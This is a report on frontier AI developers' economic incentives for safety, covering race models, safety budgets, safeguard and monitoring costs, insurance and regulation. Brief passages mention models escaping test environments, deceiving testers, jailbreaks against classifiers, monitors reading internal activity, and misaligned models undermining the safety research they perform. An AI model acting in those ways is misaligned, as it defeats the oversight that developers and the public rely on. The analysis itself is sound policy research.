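| Value of the winner compared with a loser | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 8% | 49% |
| 4 times | 50% | 75% |
| 10 times | 95% | 81% |

A flat tax on every developer's final value wouldn't change this ratio. If a winner worth $400 billion and a loser worth $100 billion each gave up a fifth, the winner would still be worth four times as much. Taking a fifth only of the value above $100 billion would reduce the ratio to 3.4. Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's revenue is capped, so it takes a larger share of a modest success than of an enormous one, which slightly increases OpenAI's relative gain from winning.

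### How far the models apply to profits

The models agree most about the prize and least about money.

| | More money for each developer | More developers | A bigger prize for winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | sooner; safer in a small field, riskier in a large one | riskier | assume that it is very large |
| Gan | not included | riskier | riskier |
| Polborn | not included | safer beyond two, if the prize is small next to the loss | riskier |
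| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* | profits matter, but development costs nothing | only two firms | racing more likely if profits grow faster with progress |
| Choi and colleagues | not included | two firms release earlier or later than is best for both | earlier release |
| Bova and colleagues | not included | riskier | riskier, if winning gains more than losing |

Only Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues directly address what happens when developers have more to spend, and their answer depends on a market size that nobody has measured. None of these models includes the whole loop in which customers' payments buy compute, the compute is used to train a better model, and the better model attracts more customers, so they can't show how a ten-percentage-point fall in developers' margins this year would affect the next training run.

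The models are more useful for comparing a short fall in profit margins with a lasting one. A short price war would leave developers with less money but barely reduce the prize for winning the race, since they would still expect large profits afterwards. With only a few developers, this could increase risk, because they would have as much reason to hurry and less money for safety.

If developers instead came to believe that margins would stay thin even for the winner, they would have less reason to race, and investors would have less reason to fund it. The same would happen if they expected the owners of distribution and cloud services to keep most of the gains whichever model was best. But a company such as Google, which owns both a frontier model and the route to customers, would still stand to gain from winning.

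## Whether richer developers spend more on safety

In some of these models, extra money makes developers safer, as long as they spend enough of it on safety work. Developers publish very little that would show whether they do. The evidence is mostly a few percentages, some lists of teams and grades from outside reviewers.

### What counts as safety spending

Alignment researchers try to make models behave as people intend, and interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside them. Evaluators test whether a model could, for example, help with a cyberattack or would deceive its testers. Safeguards at inference, such as classifiers that block dangerous requests, run whenever someone uses the model. Security stops thieves from copying a model and the model from escaping its test environment.

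Much safety work also improves the product. Customers want a model that follows instructions, and security protects trade secrets as well as the public. Suppose a developer spends $100 million each on instruction-following, interpretability, classifiers and security. It could justifiably report a safety budget of $100 million or $400 million, depending on what it counts.

Some safety measures barely appear as spending. In August 2026 OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure environments after finding that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The delay to Astra may have been expensive, but a safety budget would not include it, because many of the chips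 did other work.

### What developers disclose

The most useful published figure is from Anthropic, which used about 6% of its research and development compute for safety work and about 12% for AI-driven research between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). These categories may overlap, since AI also does safety research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers report three things, including how they divide their compute.

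The 6% figure is based on best-effort labels for a single week, as Gan points out. A large training run that started or finished that week could have changed it a lot. For example, if safety work used 6 out of 100 units of compute and a training run that used 50 ended, safety's share would double to 12% without any increase in safety work.

Anthropic also warns that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute doesn't measure the company's total effort on it (IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026)). For example, an interpretability team might have a large payroll but need few chips.

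The 6% is not much easier to check with the prospectus, because Anthropic says it assesses compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", but it can be roughly converted into dollars. At least 73% of compute spending in the first half of 2026, or about $6.5 billion, was not used to serve paying customers. If all of that was research, 6% of it comes to $390 million, or 2.4% of revenue. Actual spending on safety compute is probably somewhat lower, since the $6.5 billion also covers free users, but safety researchers' pay would be an additional expense.

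Figures on safety staff are even scarcer. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly comparison of AI companies, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute asked developers how many technical staff their safety teams had. Only Z.ai, the Chinese developer also known as Zhipu, gave a number.

| Developer | Safety staff | Safety compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | teams named, no headcount | about 6% of research compute in one week |
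| OpenAI | teams named, no headcount | only the cost of monitoring |
| Google DeepMind | no headcount | missing |
| Meta | teams named, no headcount | missing |
| xAI | reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful team | missing |
| Z.ai | more than 10, on product safety | missing |

Headcounts may soon be a poorer measure of safety work, because AI is doing more of it. In August, one of Anthropic's monitoring systems checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents and blocked about one in 47,000, IT之家 reports. Another flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and about 50 of them went to human reviewers. A rich developer can buy far more oversight this way than by hiring people. But Nolan reports that Anthropic warns investors that misaligned models could undermine the safety research they perform, so developers may not be able to trust all the extra work.

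### What safeguards cost

Gertz and Kilcrease relay an estimate that safeguards take 5% to 16% of inference compute, which seems to combine statements from two companies about different things. The lower figure matches Amodei's statement in *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, that classifiers against biological weapons came close to 5% of total inference costs for some of Anthropic's models. The upper figure matches OpenAI's October 2025 announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that checks content against a written policy. OpenAI said there that safety reasoning had taken as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

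So 5% and 16% are not the low and high estimates of one quantity. Other published figures use different bases again.

| Safeguard | Reported cost | Percentage of what |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers | 23.7% | inference compute before adding them |
| Anthropic's classifiers on some models, January 2026 | nearly 5% | total inference cost |
| OpenAI's safety reasoning in some launches, 2025 | up to 16% | total compute |
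| OpenAI's monitoring, August 2026 | roughly 20% | the inference compute it monitors |

With an overhead of 23.7%, a task that needed 100 units of compute now needs 123.7, so the classifiers use 19% of the total. In Anthropic's tests, they cut the success rate of attempted jailbreaks (tricks to get past a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip designed to make such screening faster.

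*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's new monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. OpenAI first required this for training and tests in which its stronger models used tools, then for all use of Astra with tools. It has not disclosed what share of its total compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. If the share were half, a 20% cost on that half would add 10% to OpenAI's whole inference bill.

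Safeguards can also come to need much less computation. Anthropic found in 2025 that a small addition to the main model detected harmful content about as well as a separate classifier that added around 25% to the computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also from Anthropic, reports a system that uses a fortieth as much computation as the company's baseline classifier and refuses only 0.05% of real traffic. Even if the baseline used as much computation as the model itself, the new system would add only 2.5%. A developer's safeguards may therefore improve while its spending on them falls.

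These sums are fairly small for a developer with good margins. If Anthropic's serving costs fall within the range given earlier, classifiers costing 5% of that amount would take between 0.8% and 2.9% of its third-quarter revenue, which it could easily pay out of its gross profit. The expense would matter much more to a developer that barely covered its serving costs, which gives some support to the view that profit makes caution affordable.

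### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Its work moved into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

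OpenAI's sales were rising quickly at the time, so rising revenue wasn't enough to protect the promise. But the company was also losing billions of dollars a year, and other teams wanted the same chips. The episode is therefore better evidence about a fast-growing company with scarce compute than about a profitable one.

The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fixed stock of compute and OpenAI's use kept growing. Josh You writes in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that OpenAI's spending on compute has risen about threefold a year. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by July 2023, used 50 in the following year and tripled its use each year after that. It would use 2,000 units over the four years, and the 20 units it had promised would be 1% of them.

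OpenAI still does a good deal of safety research. Its survey answers list teams or projects on interpretability, dangerous capabilities, oversight and the automation of alignment research. Its monitoring, which has a 20% overhead (unrelated to the 20% promised in 2023), must now cost a substantial amount. But without seeing its budgets, outsiders can't tell whether these teams together receive more than Superalignment would have.

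The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has promised $25 billion for health research and technical solutions to "AI resilience". In March 2026 it committed at least $1 billion of this for the next twelve months. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that resilience is one of the main areas for that first $1 billion and includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. It did not say how the Foundation would divide the money between health and resilience. Resilience, in the sense of strengthening society against AI's effects, is also a much broader aim than alignment.

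### Ten times the money, half the share

A developer can spend far more on safety while giving it a lower priority. In this invented example, the research budget grows twentyfold in three years.

| | First year | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| Research budget | $500m | $10bn |
| Safety research | $50m | $500m |
| Capability research | $450m | $9.5bn |
| Safety's share | 10% | 5% |

The developer's safety budget has grown tenfold, but its capability research budget has grown 21-fold. The developer could truthfully advertise the increase in safety spending, while critics could rightly complain that spending on capability research has grown faster.

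Something like this may have happened at Anthropic, although only the increase in the amount spent on safety is reasonably clear. The company spent $433 million on compute in 2023, according to Josh You's figures. If research took 73% of compute in the third quarter of 2026 and safety took 6% of that, safety compute was running at about $1.7 billion a year, roughly four times the company's total compute spending in 2023. Without a comparable figure for earlier years, we can't tell whether safety's share has gone up or down.

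As in the small contest described earlier, the amount of compute spent on safety matters more if safety research carries over from one model to the next, and the share matters more if each model brings new problems. In the model of one developer, Gan assumes the second case, so safety knowledge depends only on the share. In this model, raising the share from 5% to 14.8% for the whole period, with the extra compute taken from customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%.

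A falling share can reflect a plan to concentrate safety work early, when what is learned protects against more of the danger still to come. In Gan's schedule for doing this, safety starts with more than a third of compute and falls to 5% by the halfway point in capability. Anthropic's safety share in July was probably around 4% of all its compute, below even that 5%. Gan's percentages rest on an assumed scenario, so the comparison doesn't show that 4% is too little, but it does suggest that developers aren't concentrating their safety work early.

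Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2024 that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6% covers only compute, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but Anthropic would have to spend very heavily on salaries for safety work to reach a third.

### Income and safety grades

The index allows a rough comparison between developers' income and their safety practices. In the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from testing for dangerous capabilities to protecting whistleblowers.

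| Developer | Finances | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | close to breaking even in early 2026 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | $20.9bn operating loss in 2025 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | owner very profitable | C | C |
| Meta | very profitable | D | D+ |
| xAI | owned by SpaceX since February 2026 | D | F |

The richest companies do not score best. Anthropic and OpenAI rank first and second, although Google and Meta, in third and fourth, made far larger profits. Alibaba, also large and profitable, received a D-. If only revenue from AI models counts, the ranking gives more support to the idea that income helps, since Anthropic and OpenAI earn a great deal from their models.

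However, Anthropic already had the best grade in the first index, a C, while the other five companies got D+ or lower (*IEEE Spectrum*, quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*). Its revenue that year was $386 million, roughly a tenth of what OpenAI reportedly earned. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and their priorities explain its early lead better than its income does.

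Grades also don't follow revenue closely over time. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about eightfold between the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, but its grade stayed at C+. xAI's grade fell even though it gained a much richer owner, SpaceX. Meta's grade improved slightly, but Meta was already rich. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also found that the top four companies had weakened their earlier commitments to pause.

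A company could do more safety work and still get the same C+, because reviewers may expect more as models become more dangerous. The summer edition also added indicators for safety incidents and military use, which could lower a company's grade even if its research didn't change.

The index measures openness as well as safety. The five companies that answered its survey ranked above the four that didn't. Openness probably raises a company's score directly, because answering the survey is one of the indicators and reviewers can't give credit for work they don't know about. A developer with a large but secret safety programme would score badly.

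Nine companies are too few to separate the effect of income on safety practices from the effects of other differences between the companies. Some sell mainly to businesses and others to consumers, and several, including Mistral and DeepSeek, release open weights. They also operate under different laws, and the reviewers thought that Z.ai's rating largely reflected Chinese regulation. Anthropic and Z.ai, which listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, publish detailed accounts, and their businesses consist almost entirely of AI models, so their income and safety practices can be compared more closely than those of most of the others. But two cases under different laws can't establish a pattern.

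Researchers can also estimate safety spending by counting published papers. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares how much safety research each company publishes with its reputation among people who work on AI safety. They usually rank Anthropic first, Google DeepMind and OpenAI tied for second, then Meta and xAI. Counting papers leaves out security, classifiers and unpublished work, which are probably among the most expensive parts of a safety budget.

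### Money from outside the safety teams

Outside funding can support research that no developer would pay for, including research that might embarrass developers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that individual companies tend to invest too little in society's ability to withstand AI failures because the benefits are shared by society as a whole. Its examples of private funding include a $2 million fund from Microsoft and OpenAI, which is tiny compared with either company's spending on compute.

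Philanthropists have given more. Coefficient Giving, funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, invited proposals in 2025 for about $40 million of technical safety research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly distributes the money of the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave about $34 million that year, though not all of it for AI safety. The British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute. The institute also runs the Alignment Project, which had £27 million for outside researchers by early 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

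The two philanthropic programmes and the Alignment Project total about $110 million. At the rate estimated above, Anthropic would spend that much on safety compute in less than a month. Outside researchers can do a lot with the money, because much useful work needs people more than chips. But they can't install classifiers in a developer's product or secure its data centres, so their work can't replace the developer's own spending on safety.

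Newly rich employees could soon add substantially to outside funding. Amodei writes that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff have pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company has promised to match. The $2.0 billion charge for matched donations in the third quarter suggests that the giving has begun. Donors choose their own causes, and many may prefer global health or animal welfare. If employees gave away $20 billion over ten years and a tenth went to AI safety, the field would gain $200 million a year, nearly twice as much as those three programmes combined.

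Donors may be reluctant to fund work that could hurt a company whose shares they hold, and researchers may avoid criticising the source of their grants. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic. Donors can reduce this problem by selling their shares first or by letting an independent body choose the projects.

Much of the new money also depends on developers' profits. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly its stake in OpenAI, and the value of Anthropic employees' pledges depends on Anthropic's share price. If a price war made investors expect low profits for years, developers would have less money for their own safety teams, and the donors who might have made up the shortfall would have less to give.

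## Who in the supply chain has reason to pay for safer models

Customers could pay for safety too. A firm that loses money when its AI makes mistakes has a reason to pay more for a safer model. How much safety this funds depends on who bears the harm from mistakes and how developers and customers divide the gain from preventing it.

### How a developer and its customers share the gain

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one developer that supplies several competing application firms. AI lowers the firms' production costs but also causes accidents. A travel agency's chatbot might, for example, give unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The firms bear the cost of accidents, through lost reputation or fines, and the developer bears none of it directly. The model has four steps:

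1. The developer decides how much to spend on making its model safer.
2. Each firm negotiates its own fee with the developer.
3. Each firm decides how much safety work to add, for example by training the model further on its own data.
4. The firms compete for customers.

The developer cares about accidents only because firms will pay more for a safer model. How much more they pay depends on the developer's bargaining power, a number between 0 and 1. With a flat subscription fee, bargaining power is the developer's share of the gain from each deal. If a firm gains $10 million from using the model and the developer's bargaining power is 0.4, the developer gets $4 million on top of the cost of serving the firm.

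In this invented example, the developer's bargaining power is again 0.4. The firms gain because they have fewer accidents and less safety work of their own to do.

| Developer's safety spending | Gain to all firms before higher fees | Industry's net gain | Higher fees paid to developer | Developer's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $30m | $20m | $12m | $2m |
| $20m | $50m | $30m | $20m | $0 |
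| $30m | $62m | $32m | $24.8m | –$5.2m |
| $40m | $70m | $30m | $28m | –$12m |

The industry as a whole does best if the developer spends $30 million. The developer stops at $10 million, because the next $10 million would bring in only $8 million of fees. With a bargaining power of 0.8 it would spend $20 million, which is still too little.

The firms would gain by paying for the missing safety work together. But they negotiate separately, after the developer has made its decision, and a firm that paid extra on its own would also help its competitors.

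Usage-based fees weaken the developer's incentive further. They raise the cost of every sale, so a firm that pays them loses business to its rivals and won't agree to pay as much in total. In Tsoy's formulas, this can reduce the developer's share of the gain to little more than half its bargaining power. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from such fees.

Tsoy finds that when firms can switch to a cheap open-weight model, a developer has to lower its fees but spends as much on safety as before. The alternative reduces what firms will pay for the developer's model overall, but each improvement in safety still adds the same amount to the fee. Thinner margins therefore needn't make a developer careless about everyday errors, provided it stays in business. Firms that do switch generally end up with less safe products, because they no longer benefit from the developer's safety work.

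### Competition between application firms

Application firms, by contrast, tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Suppose two rivals can each spend $3 million to prevent $2 million of accidents, and that the safer firm also takes $2 million of profit from the other. Each gains by spending the money, whatever its rival does. If both spend it, neither takes profit from the other, and each is $1 million worse off than if neither had, though their customers get safer products. Competition has the opposite effect in most of the race models, because developers in those models win by being fast.

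When more firms buy from the developer, each one earns less and spends less on its own safety work, but the developer spends more because it can charge more customers for the same improvement. With enough firms, the developer may do all the safety work itself.

Until then, the firms make up for whatever safety work the developer leaves undone. If the developer does more, they do less, and their products are exactly as safe as before. In these cases the developer's underinvestment wastes money without causing more accidents, because several firms repeat work that the developer could have done once.

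In Tsoy's model, minimum standards never reduce safety, and strict ones raise it but lower profits. In the table, requiring the developer to spend $20 million would raise the industry's net gain from $20 million to $30 million and reduce the developer's from $2 million to nothing. If the rule required $30 million and the developer earned only $4 million from these firms in other ways, the developer would lose money and leave the market. Application firms might stop using AI if the standard applied to them and was too strict.

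Tsoy also considers making the developer liable for part of the cost of accidents. If this only moves existing liability from the firms to the developer, nobody's safety spending changes, because the developer raises its fees to cover the cost.

All these results concern frequent, fairly small errors, which become rarer at a predictable rate as developers and firms do more safety training. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks. Tsoy also assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly and that AI doesn't let one firm drive its competitors out of business.

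### How a weak standard can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer and an application firm that first agree how to split the revenue from a product. The developer then makes its AI model safe to some level, and the firm adds to that. The paper assumes that safer products earn more.

In the simplest case, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it contributes. If the two companies split revenue equally, each contributes 0.25, for a total of 0.5, and earns a profit of 0.1875.

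Now suppose a regulator requires the application firm's product to reach a safety level of 0.49, which it already exceeds. The developer can then contribute nothing and rely on the firm to meet the standard alone, while still collecting half the revenue, 0.245, at no cost. Safety falls to 0.49, and the firm's profit falls to about 0.005, just enough to keep it in business. With these numbers, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the legal minimum. A lower standard has no effect, and one moderately above 0.5 raises safety.

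A standard for both companies works much better. If the developer has to reach 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Each company's safety work also earns money for the other, which neither takes into account when it decides alone. Both would like to promise to do more, but without a rule neither could trust the other to keep the promise.

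Unlike Laufer and colleagues, Tsoy doesn't find that weak standards backfire, and attributes the difference to their simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain alone can explain the difference. Laufer and colleagues assume that the companies fix their shares of revenue before the developer invests, so the developer can leave the work to the firm without lowering its own share. In Tsoy's model, they agree on the fee after the developer invests, so a developer that has left more work to the firm has a less valuable model to sell and gets a lower fee.

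Suppose, in the same example, that the two companies wait until the developer has invested, then set a flat fee that splits equally whatever revenue remains after the firm's safety costs. The developer now earns 0.1875 if it contributes 0.25 and 0.125 if it contributes nothing, so it no longer has reason to stop contributing under a standard of 0.49.

Actual contracts probably include both kinds. An application firm that pays a list price buys a model that already exists, which is closer to Tsoy's assumption. Apple's multi-year agreement with Google may have set some terms before Google finished the models it will supply, which would be closer to the other assumption.

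### What businesses, consumers, governments and developers pay for

Application firms will pay for safety only to the extent that accidents cost them money, which depends largely on their own customers. Gertz and Kilcrease distinguish four final markets for AI: businesses, consumers, governments and the developer's own use.

A business that uses AI bears the cost of mistakes in its work, leaks of its data and breaches of the rules it must follow, so it will pay for reliability, security and ways to supervise the AI. This incentive is strongest in regulated industries. An electricity company, for example, could face lawsuits and lasting damage to its reputation if an AI system disrupted the supply.

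A business that wants a safe model may not be able to identify one. Developers describe each new model's abilities and risks in a model card, but these cards follow no common format and are written mainly for technical readers. Gertz and Kilcrease think businesses may buy riskier AI than they want, or decide not to buy any. They cite government surveys in which only 18% of American businesses used AI for any business function.

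Consumers can suffer from bad advice, loss of privacy or emotional dependence on a chatbot, but they struggle to judge these risks before they start using a product. Few people read the terms of online services. Someone may worry about thieves stealing their data but not care whether the same AI makes cyberattacks easier in general. Companies that rely on advertising have little commercial reason to discourage heavy use. American courts are now considering several cases in which people killed themselves or others after long conversations with chatbots.

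Governments have the broadest interest in safety, since they must deal with the consequences of an attack or a disaster whoever caused it. They are also the least tolerant of unpredictable behaviour in military systems. They can require safeguards in their contracts, and these may become standard across the industry. But a government may also want a developer to remove restrictions, as the Pentagon did with Claude. A buyer can demand AI that is reliable for its own purposes without wanting it to refuse dangerous uses.

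Developers that use their own models are harmed by faulty code, failed experiments and stolen secrets. But no outside customer asks about safeguards, and a company may see little need for them in a model it never plans to release. Gertz and Kilcrease give the hypothetical example of a biotech company that automates its research in secret and accidentally creates a dangerous pathogen. Keeping a model inside the company limits the number of people who could misuse it. Still, as AI does more AI research, internal use may become the most dangerous use of AI, and customers have no influence over it.

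### Do business buyers reject unsafe models?

There is little evidence on who in the supply chain has reason to pay for safer models. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 people who make decisions about AI platforms. Their leading measures of success in the first half of 2026 were higher productivity (55%) and lower costs (51%). Futurum Group also thinks that buyers are paying more attention to reliability and security. The survey figures don't show whether buyers would turn down an unsafe model, and buyers who care about productivity have reason to want a reliable model whether or not they care about safety.

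Buyers' choices suggest that price matters a great deal. Lindy, Airbnb and DoorDash all adopted Chinese models despite their generally weaker safeguards. A company that uses a model to sort email or answer guests' questions loses nothing if the model would also help a stranger write malicious software.

Businesses seem to care how developers handle their data. Mowshowitz mentions data-retention issues with the Fable model among the reasons for Anthropic's weaker third quarter. Such issues would harm the buyers themselves, though, and none of these examples involves a company rejecting a model because it might endanger other people.

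### What insurers' exclusions change

Insurance affects how much a business gains from buying safer AI. Suppose a company has a 1% chance each year of facing a $20 million claim because of its AI, and a safer model would remove that chance. The safer model would prevent an average of $200,000 in claims a year. If the company's ordinary liability policy would pay the claim, and the premium is the same whichever model it uses, the company has little financial reason to pay extra for the safer one. If the policy excludes AI, the company should be willing to pay at least $200,000 more a year.

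Until recently, most policies were of the first kind. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that insurers absorbed losses from AI because their standard policies didn't exclude them, an arrangement lawyers call "silent AI". In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the wording that most American general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel. Of the two narrower versions, one applies only to personal and advertising injury, and the other only to injury and damage from a company's products and completed work.

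It is not yet clear how many insurers will use AI exclusions. Alana McMullin, an insurance disputes lawyer, said in Jergler's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use them, but that their use might not become clear until policies came up for renewal. In September, a think tank found that most insurers' wording still didn't mention AI, which leaves claims open to dispute (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). By November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies.

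Exclusions give companies a reason to buy safer AI only if the companies know about them. Lucas reports that most clients have not checked their cover. Erin Kenneally makes a similar claim in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (2026). However, Kenneally's company benefits from this concern because it aims to sell insurers the evidence they need to price AI risks. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

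Insurers have good reason to be nervous about AI, because one error can repeat thousands of times. Lyons gives the example of a badly adjusted vision system that passes an entire run of defective products before anyone notices. An error can also repeat across companies. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $1 million claim. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million every year. If they all use the same model and a single flaw affects them all, it pays nothing in most years but has a 1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. AI is therefore harder to insure when a few developers supply nearly everyone.

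Specialist insurance may eventually fill the gap, as it did after insurers began to exclude losses from hacking about twenty years ago. Gertz and Kilcrease consider the market for AI insurance underdeveloped. An insurer that charged less to cover safer models would do some of the checking that buyers can't do themselves, but it would have reason to check only for harms that could lead to claims against its clients.

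### The harms that no customer pays to prevent

According to Nolan, Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Customers give that danger little weight when they choose which model to buy.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A company that would bear a hundred-thousandth of the damage has an expected loss of $1,000 a year. Switching to another model would save it even less, because everyone else would keep using the first one and the disaster would be almost as likely as before.

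Developers have even less commercial reason to prevent harms that their customers want to cause. A criminal planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon would pay more for a model without safeguards. The victims have usually bought nothing from the developer, and the same is true of people harmed when a model escapes control during internal research or when a developer hurries because its rivals do.

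Moving profits to another layer of the supply chain wouldn't give companies a reason to pay for protecting people who aren't their customers. Apple has a reason to protect iPhone owners from a harmful assistant, and a cloud company has a reason to protect its clients' data. Neither earns more by protecting anyone else. Governments come closest to paying on the public's behalf, but their contracts cover only the AI they buy.

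Customers do pay for some things that also protect other people, such as better security and models that reliably follow instructions. They have the least reason to pay for safeguards against extreme misuse. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons, for example, don't benefit a law firm reviewing contracts, and they occasionally block legitimate requests. Anthropic pays for them anyway, so customer demand is not its only motive. But if a developer with thin margins had to save money, it could remove these safeguards without losing customers.

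## Which firms regulators must reach

If customers won't pay to protect strangers, that protection has to come from a company's own choice or from the law. Lawmakers then have to decide which companies to bind. The companies that earn the most can afford to comply, but they may not control the danger. If competition passed most of the industry's profit to Apple, Apple still couldn't stop a thief from copying a model out of a developer's data centre.

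### What each kind of company can prevent

| | Harm it can best prevent | Ability to pay | Finding and inspecting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developers | dangerous abilities, theft of a model, accidents in training and internal use | high at Anthropic, dependent on investors at OpenAI | few companies, but much of the riskiest work is private |
| Application firms | errors in a particular job, AI agents with too much freedom | mostly unknown | thousands of companies |
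| Distribution owners | harm to consumers from a default assistant or an app | very high | few and well known |
| Cloud companies | large training runs by dangerous customers | very high | few, with large buildings |
| Chip makers | sales to dangerous buyers | very high | few, but chips can move after the sale |

A developer works with a model before anyone else does. It can test for dangerous abilities during training, limit what its own staff do with the model and secure the weights (the numbers that make up the model). Most of the extreme harms that no customer pays to prevent start with the developer, whatever its profit margin.

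An application firm knows what the model is used for and decides what it may do, such as whether an AI agent can only draft a payment or also send it. An AI regulator could not inspect thousands of these firms, but many of them are banks, hospitals or airlines that other regulators already supervise.

Apple or Google could remove a harmful app from its store within hours. That would protect ordinary users but wouldn't stop a criminal who runs the model on rented chips.

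Cloud companies can see how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which is often enough to notice a large training run. In January 2024 the American government proposed requiring them to identify foreign customers and report such runs. But the companies can't easily tell what the finished model will be able to do.

Chip makers see even less once they have delivered the chips. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in December about chips allegedly diverted to China through a customer called Megaspeed. Huang said he hadn't known of any diversion.

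A regulator can put a duty on the developer even if other firms receive most of the money, because the developer can pass the cost on by raising its prices. In the earlier law firm example, the developer received $40 and paid $20 for computing. If a safety rule cost every developer $2, the price could rise to about $42. But if customers could switch to an open-weight model whose host wasn't covered by the rule, the developer might have to absorb the cost. Its gross profit would then fall from $20 to $18, or from $5 to $3 at the squeezed price of $25. A rule therefore hurts developers with thin margins most when it doesn't cover their cheapest competitors.

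### The triggers already in law

Laws on frontier models mostly identify them by training compute, counted in operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication).

| Law | Whom it covers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; more duties above $500m of annual revenue | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | nearly the same developers | signed in December 2025, applies from January 2027 |
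| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | providers of models above roughly 10²³ operations; more duties above 10²⁵ | duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU Digital Markets Act | very large companies whose platforms have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU | in force; the first companies had to comply by March 2024 |

An Nvidia H100 chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at $2 an hour. The EU's higher threshold corresponds to about $14 million, and its lower one to about $140,000.

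California imposes more duties on larger frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a report on a new model's uses, limits and risks. Those with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and update it at least once a year. California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the text of SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a developer's work will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage. The definition covers "development, storage, use, or deployment", so it includes models that are never released.

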